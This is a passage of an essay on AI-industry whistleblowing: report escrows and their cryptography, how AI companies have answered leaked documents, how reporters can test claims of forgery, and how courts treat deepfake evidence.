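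The model did not include false allegations, so its numbers are best read as a guide to which factors matter. The escrow's benefit depended heavily on how many victims already complained directly. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% would do so, the escrow slightly reduced investigations. In the original case, it also stopped helping if more than about a quarter of direct complainants switched to the escrow, because some of their complaints then stayed there permanently.

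### Five engineers who saw the same thing

The same trade-off is easy to see at an AI developer. Suppose that five engineers know a safety test was faked, and that each decides independently what to do. With no escrow, each has a 10% chance of reporting alone. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Now suppose that they can use an escrow that needs two deposits, that each has a 40% chance of making one, and that nobody reports alone any more. The regulator hears nothing if there are no deposits or only one, so the chance that it receives a report is:

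1 − 0.6⁵ − (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) = 0.66

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All the figures are invented.

| What each engineer does | What reaches the regulator | Chance that a report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% report alone | Any report | 41% |
| 40% deposit | Two or more deposits | 66% |
| 25% deposit | Two or more deposits | 37% |
| 40% deposit | Three or more deposits | 32% |
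| 20% deposit and 5% report alone | Two or more deposits, or any direct report | 45% |

At a 25% deposit rate, the escrow is worse than having none, even though two and a half times as many engineers are willing to act. The two arrangements work equally well at about 27%. In the last row, as many engineers are willing to act as in the third, but one in five of them still reports directly, which is enough to make the escrow worthwhile. Ayres and Unkovic likewise wanted depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone at any time.

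Any report released from the escrow also has at least two witnesses. A regulator might prefer a 37% chance of getting two matching accounts to a 41% chance of getting, usually, only one.

Depositing reports works badly for small groups. If only two engineers know about the fake test, the chance that both deposit is 16%, while the chance that at least one would have reported alone is 19%. Only a handful of people may know about many of the most serious problems at a frontier developer.

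The engineers' decisions also won't be independent. If a colleague's dismissal has frightened everyone, all five may stay away. Suppose that half the time nobody deposits, and the other half each engineer has an 80% chance of depositing. Each engineer's average chance is still 40%, but the chance of a report falls from 66% to about 50%.

Escrows have had mixed results in practice. Ayres and Unkovic describe one in Nebraska for people trying to settle lawsuits, which received 252 offers and led to only one settlement. Another, for Yale students who were too shy to tell someone they were interested, matched 856 couples from 5,143 entries. Those students named more than six people each on average, which gave them several chances of a match. An engineer is unlikely to have six safety violations to report, so an escrow for whistleblowers would probably produce fewer matches per person.

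### Callisto, Psst and a straight line

Ayres and Unkovic wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet built an escrow for allegations. Three years later Callisto, an American nonprofit, opened one for students who had experienced sexual assault. In 2018 its staff and a group of academic cryptographers published a design in which even the operator can't read a deposit until it matches another.

The core of it is school geometry. Two points fix a straight line, but one point doesn't, because any number of lines pass through it. The student's software turns the accused person's name into a secret line:

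y = mx + b

The number b is the key that unlocks the report. The software converts the student's verified identity into a value of x and calculates y. It then lodges the point (x, y) with the locked report and a coded label used to find matching reports. Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7. One student has x = 2 and lodges the point (2, 13), but nobody can work out the 7 from that point alone. A second student, with x = 5, names the same person, so the software uses the same line and lodges (5, 22). The two points give a slope of (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, so b = 13 − (3 × 2) = 7, which lets a lawyer unlock both reports. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

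If one student deposits twice under the same identity, both deposits produce the same point, so the reports stay sealed. A thief with a copy of the database might try to compute the line for every professor at a university, so a separate server adds a secret value to the calculation and limits how often anyone can use the server.

The design doesn't transfer easily to AI developers, because it relies on both people entering exactly the same name. If they entered "OpenAI", the software could match unrelated deposits, such as one about a faked test and another about a manager's expenses. If they described the problem instead, one engineer might write "skipped bio evals" and another "CBRN testing incomplete", and the software would find no match. The software could offer a fixed list of models, months and types of problem, but the worst problems may be ones nobody thought to list.

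Psst already offers tech workers an escrow and relies on people to match similar concerns. A lawyer can recognise when two engineers are describing the same problem. But workers have to trust Psst's staff to keep their reports secret, which a cryptographic escrow largely avoids. Insiders at AI developers can therefore already use a matching escrow, but cryptographic and regulator-run versions for them are still only ideas.

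### How an escrow can fail

An engineer who wants her complaint released might pose as two people. The straight-line method prevents this only if each person can have only one identity, and an engineer may have a work account, a contractor's account and a friend who will lend her a third. Lawyers who have met both sources are a better safeguard. An online system could use a linkable ring signature, which reveals when one person has signed twice but not who it was. Two real people can also agree on a false story. Ayres and Unkovic accept that collusion may be more likely in an escrow than with public complaints, and suggest looking for signs that the two don't know each other. That check can't rule out collusion between colleagues on a ten-person team, because they do know each other.

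A company could also use an escrow to look for whistleblowers. A manager who suspected that someone had complained could file a matching complaint, and if the escrow introduced the two depositors, he would learn the whistleblower's name. The escrow should therefore tell depositors nothing about a match until a lawyer has spoken to each of them separately.

Any escrow whose contents somebody can read is vulnerable to hackers and court orders. A developer suing a suspected leaker might demand the escrow's files, and the operator might fail to block the demand. Encryption leaves the operator little to hand over, although its records of who logged in and when could still identify someone. A store of full safety reports would be an even more attractive target, since it might contain prompts that defeat several companies' safeguards. This is a strong argument for depositing hashes instead of full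 documents wherever hashes are good enough.

Encryption makes emergencies harder to deal with. If an engineer writes that Monday's test will connect an unsafe model to the internet, she can't wait months for a colleague to make a matching deposit. A lawyer who read her report would call her that day, but while the report is encrypted, nobody can see that it is urgent. An escrow for AI safety therefore needs to start with a question, such as whether anyone could be hurt within the next month, and should send people who answer yes straight to a lawyer or the authorities.

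Political pressure on regulators is harder to prevent. The people who run regulators usually answer to politicians, and AI executives fund political campaigns. An official could leave a report unread or tell the company about it. An insider could lodge copies with two authorities, such as California's attorney general and the EU AI Office, so that neither could suppress the report alone. But the 2016 federal law that protects people who give trade secrets to officials applies only to American officials, so an engineer in San Francisco should ask a lawyer before sending a file to Brussels.

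Delay can also be unfair to the accused company because, as Ayres and Unkovic point out, an escrow preserves the accuser's evidence but not the defendant's. Suppose two engineers' deposits about a 2026 test are matched in 2029. The engineers have detailed statements from the time, but the company may have deleted the logs showing that it repeated the test a week later and the model passed. It would help if deposits expired after perhaps two years, when the escrow's operator would ask each depositor to report directly or withdraw.

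Depositing a record with a regulator does not correct it if it was false from the start. If a manager changes "4 of 200" to "0 of 200" before lodging a test report, the regulator receives an authentic document with a false number, and a leaked copy of the true version will look like the forgery. An official who trusted the deposited records too much would side with the company. To find out which version is right, investigators would have to compare the report with the raw logs of the 200 runs and with any records kept by the cloud provider or an outside evaluator.

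Managers who expect a subpoena may discuss test failures only by telephone, leaving no records to compare. A rule that developers must record the result of every safety test would make a missing record a violation. Until such a rule exists, the regulator has to rely on the people who took part in the calls, whom it can question under oath. An insider who wrote down the same evening who was on the call and what they decided can tell the regulator whom to question.

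## Answering a claim that a document is forged

A regulator's investigation can take years. In the meantime, readers have to judge a leaked document by what the newspaper reports and how the company responds.

### How AI developers have responded to real leaks

In March 2026 The Information obtained an internal memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, apparently written hours after the Trump administration announced a defence deal with OpenAI and dropped Anthropic. Amodei called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" and public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies". He then apologised "for the tone" and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). He therefore accepted that the memo was real and asked readers to give it less weight. His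 apology for the tone did not make clear whether he still thought Altman had lied.

Later that month Anthropic accidentally published part of the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. Within two days people were sharing a screenshot of what looked like a post on the company's blog, titled "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos". According to the screenshot, Anthropic had invented both the code and nearly 3,000 internal documents exposed days earlier as an April Fools' prank. *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (Thompson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak and blamed human error. The company had also sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright request to remove the material, which it would have had little reason to do if it had planted fake code for people to find.

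In this case the denial was fake, and anyone who believed the screenshot would have dismissed a real leak that the company itself had acknowledged. Reporters therefore need to authenticate denials too, by asking the press office through a contact they already have.

Anthropic did not call the real material forged in either case, and neither did Meta when Reuters asked about its chatbot rules. These few examples don't show that developers never call real documents forged, since a reporter who believed such a claim would probably not publish a story.

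Companies can also respond by attacking the source's motives, complaining that a newspaper left out context, or accusing the source of breaking confidentiality. These complaints may be fair, but none is a claim that the document is forged. A spokesperson who says that a bitter former employee stole confidential files has almost confirmed that the files are real.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most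 of a tech worker's pay.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the clause and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the clause dated from 2019. According to Hasnain, a blogger who quotes the Vox report, Kwon said the team had caught the problem about a month earlier.

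A few days later Vox published documents from former employees that cast doubt on those accounts. Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 for the holding company that managed employees' equity. Several passages in the papers gave the company almost unlimited power to take that equity back. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. The agreement that barred criticism had the signature of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

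Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature doesn't quite support that conclusion, because executives often sign long legal papers they haven't read closely. Kwon's signature is harder to explain that way, since the letter stated the threat plainly.

OpenAI's leaders accepted that the clause was real but disputed what they had known about it. A claim of forgery would probably have failed quickly, because many former employees had their own copies. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

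Because Vox published the papers themselves, readers could compare the signatures and dates with what the executives had said.

### Five steps after a denial

Suppose a newspaper covers the engineer's twelve-page test report, and the developer posts that "this document is fake". The reporter can respond in five steps.

He first asks which document and which passage the company means. It may mean a screenshot that a stranger posted after the story appeared. If it disputes only the number of failed test runs, it has more or less accepted the rest of the report.

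The next step is to find out whether the company means that the report is forged or that the newspaper took it out of context, since press statements often leave this unclear.

| Company's statement | What it disputes | What the reporter can ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody here wrote this" | The whole report | Where did you search, and will the named author say so on the record? |
| "Someone has altered this" | Particular passages | Which ones, and what did the original say? |
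| "This was an early draft" | How much the report matters | When did you finish the final version, and what changed? |
| "We can't verify this" | Nothing yet | Have you looked? |
| "Someone stole this" | How the source got it | Is it accurate? |

Third, he invites the company to produce its own copy. If the company says the model failed none of the 200 runs and the leaked report shows four failures, the two versions should differ in a way that someone can investigate. A refusal is only weak evidence against the company, because honest companies also keep documents confidential.

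The reporter can partly overcome that objection with the fourth step, offering the file to an independent examiner whom both sides accept. The examiner would compare the two versions in confidence and publish only her conclusions. Ideally, she would retrieve the company's copy from its server herself, with its edit history, because an exported copy could leave out changes. Thomson Reuters describes reference cards for American judges with questions about where evidence came from, who has handled it and whether anyone may have altered it. The examiner needs to ask the same questions, but the answers could identify the source, so the engineer has to agree beforehand and the examiner has to promise not to tell the company anything about the file's origin. Her findings could state that the record of who held the file has no gaps, without naming anyone on it.

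Finally, the newspaper tells readers what it has not verified. For example, it might write: "Two people who worked on the tests told us that the model failed four runs. The company says the report is forged but has not shown us its own version. We don't know who approved the release." If the company later produces good evidence of forgery, the newspaper should report that as prominently as the original story.

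The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to decide a claim of fakery from the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because the technology to make fakes exists nor brushing it aside, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The same approach suits newsrooms.

### When the document really is forged

An honest company has trouble proving that a report never existed. It can search its servers and find nothing, but a suspicious reader will think it deleted the file.

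Someone falsely accused in court can face the same problem. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a person in Texas whom federal prosecutors charged after an informant gave the government fabricated recordings. The government later dropped the case without explaining why in the court record, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that forensic experts caught the forgery. In the California case *Mendones*, the court caught a deepfake, but only because its maker had used obsolete technology, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*.

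A developer's denial is more credible if it is detailed, partly because a detailed denial would be easier to disprove if it were false. The developer can point to something impossible in the document, preferably something outsiders can check, such as a named author who left the company before the date on the cover. The supposed author can say publicly that she didn't write it. The developer can also explain exactly where it searched and what it searched for.

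The developer could also let an outside examiner run the search. The examiner should choose the search terms and first test the search on, say, 20 reports she already knows are genuine. If the search finds 19 of them, it would probably have found the disputed report too, if that report were in the records. The search wouldn't find a deliberately deleted report, so she would also check backups and deletion logs.

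A partly genuine forgery puts the developer in a more awkward position. Suppose a forger changes the number of failures in a test report from "4 of 200" to "40 of 200". To correct the number convincingly, the developer has to reveal that its model failed four times. It may prefer to call the whole report fake, which is misleading, or to say nothing, which leaves the false number uncorrected. Admitting the four failures will embarrass the developer for a few days, but another recipient of the original report could expose either of the other responses.

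A company's past honesty also affects how credible its denials are. In the earlier example, where companies falsely denied 10% of genuine documents, a denial lowered the chance that a document was genuine from 94% to 63%. If readers think a company falsely denies only 1%, its denial lowers that chance to about 14%. A developer that confirms genuine leaks, even embarrassing ones, is therefore easier to believe when it denies a forged one.

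### How courts decide

American courts require little proof that a document is genuine before they let a jury see it. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. A judge who thinks a memo is probably forged may still have to admit it if a reasonable juror could disagree, unless another rule, such as the one against hearsay, keeps it out. A court's decision to admit a leaked memo is therefore weak evidence that the memo is real.

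If the engineer sued her employer for retaliation, she could testify that she received the report at work and recognises it. That would normally be enough under Rule 901(a). The company would then need more than a general warning about AI to keep the report out. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains how the Iowa Supreme Court made this clear in October 2026 in *State v. Amyda*, a case about a video of a sexual assault. Police never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her room, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity.

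Tesla's failed attempt in 2023 to cast doubt on Elon Musk's recorded remarks was just as general. In American civil cases, each side can formally ask the other to admit that a piece of evidence is genuine. Tesla replied to one such request that it could neither admit nor deny the authenticity of statements Musk had allegedly made over nearly ten years, because he was the subject of many deepfakes (Boing Boing, 2023). It did not say that any particular recording was fake.

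The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this position "deeply troubling", Michigan Public (2023) reports. She wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". In a tentative order, she rejected Tesla's offer of written answers from Musk and proposed that he testify under oath, according to Fortune (2023). This was sensible, because Musk was well placed to know what he had said.

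Pfefferkorn's *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (2025) reports that similar attempts had failed from Washington, D.C., to Pennsylvania by August 2025. They also remain rare. In a survey of 931 federal judges, only 15 had faced a deepfake issue, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) concludes from the same survey that an objection supported only by the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms.

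The rarity of such cases is the main reason why the rules haven't changed. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules decided against an amendment for the time being, but kept a draft Rule 901(c) ready. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out how it would work:

1. The side that calls an item an AI fabrication has to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
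2. If it does, the side offering the item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Under the draft rule, the developer couldn't force an inquiry just by calling the engineer's report a deepfake. But if the supposed author testified that she never wrote it, and an expert found signs of AI in the file, the engineer would have to meet the higher standard. The engineer's own word would not normally be enough, because people who know a subject well can still be fooled by a fake. A timestamp, a signed email or a second recipient would then be very important.

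The draft covers only fabrications made with generative AI, so a court would apply the ordinary, lower standard if a forger had typed the same memo by hand. The committee planned to ask technical experts in the autumn whether the rule should cover other kinds of AI and whether courts need it at all. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

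A separate draft, Rule 707, would cover AI output that one side offers without an expert to explain it. It would probably apply to a company submitting an AI detector's score as proof of forgery. The company would ordinarily have to bring an expert to show that the detector works reliably on that kind of file, which is hard to do for leaked memos. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule would not take effect for more than three years.

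Courts have a good record so far of rejecting false claims of forgery, but it may not last, because most of those claims came with no evidence. A developer with a large legal budget could hire an expert to raise doubts about a genuine file, and few whistleblowers could afford to hire one in reply. A paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) also points out that evidence rules assume judges and jurors can tell genuine material from synthetic, or at least notice when they can't.

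Courts can also stop lawyers from encouraging general distrust. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), where an appeals court agreed that jurors should not see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer had told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Mitchell adds that professional rules already forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims of fakery. Press officers have no such rule, and no judge can tell a newspaper's readers to ignore a press officer's statements.

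### Warning readers without making them distrust everything

A newspaper that keeps telling readers anyone can fake a memo may help the next company that wants to deny a real one. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a more careful warning. They analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined and sorted the methods of persuasion into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear or authority. They taught these methods to some of the 749 American adults in an experiment and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Each participant rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. All the false claims came from an AI model.

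The researchers measured how much more believable participants found the true claims than the false ones. Compared with no warning, the full lesson widened that gap by 0.23 points on average, which could easily be due to chance. On claims about unfamiliar topics, it widened the gap by 0.42 points, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8. Participants' average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 with any of the warnings or with none, so the lesson did not make them cynical.

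The reminder is short but may be important. The researchers gave the same material to AI models playing survey participants. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of methods without the reminder, its average believability rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false claims did not fall. With the reminder added, its ratings distinguished true claims from false ones better than they had with no warning. People who learned the methods without the reminder did not become more cynical, so the problem may be limited to some models.

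The reminder is still worth keeping for reports about AI developers. About 65% of the false claims that Guo and colleagues analysed appealed to authority and 30% to fear. A genuine warning from a safety engineer will often appeal to both, since she has inside knowledge and is describing a danger. Readers who have learned only to distrust frightening claims from supposed insiders would dismiss her too.

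A newspaper could put a short note beside each leaked document, listing what it checked, who confirmed what and which points are still in doubt. The note could also say whether the company denying the document's authenticity had searched its files and whether it had offered its own copy. Readers would then have specific reasons to trust or doubt each side. Guo and colleagues tested short claims, not leaked documents or corporate denials, so a newspaper that adopts such notes should check whether its readers understand them.
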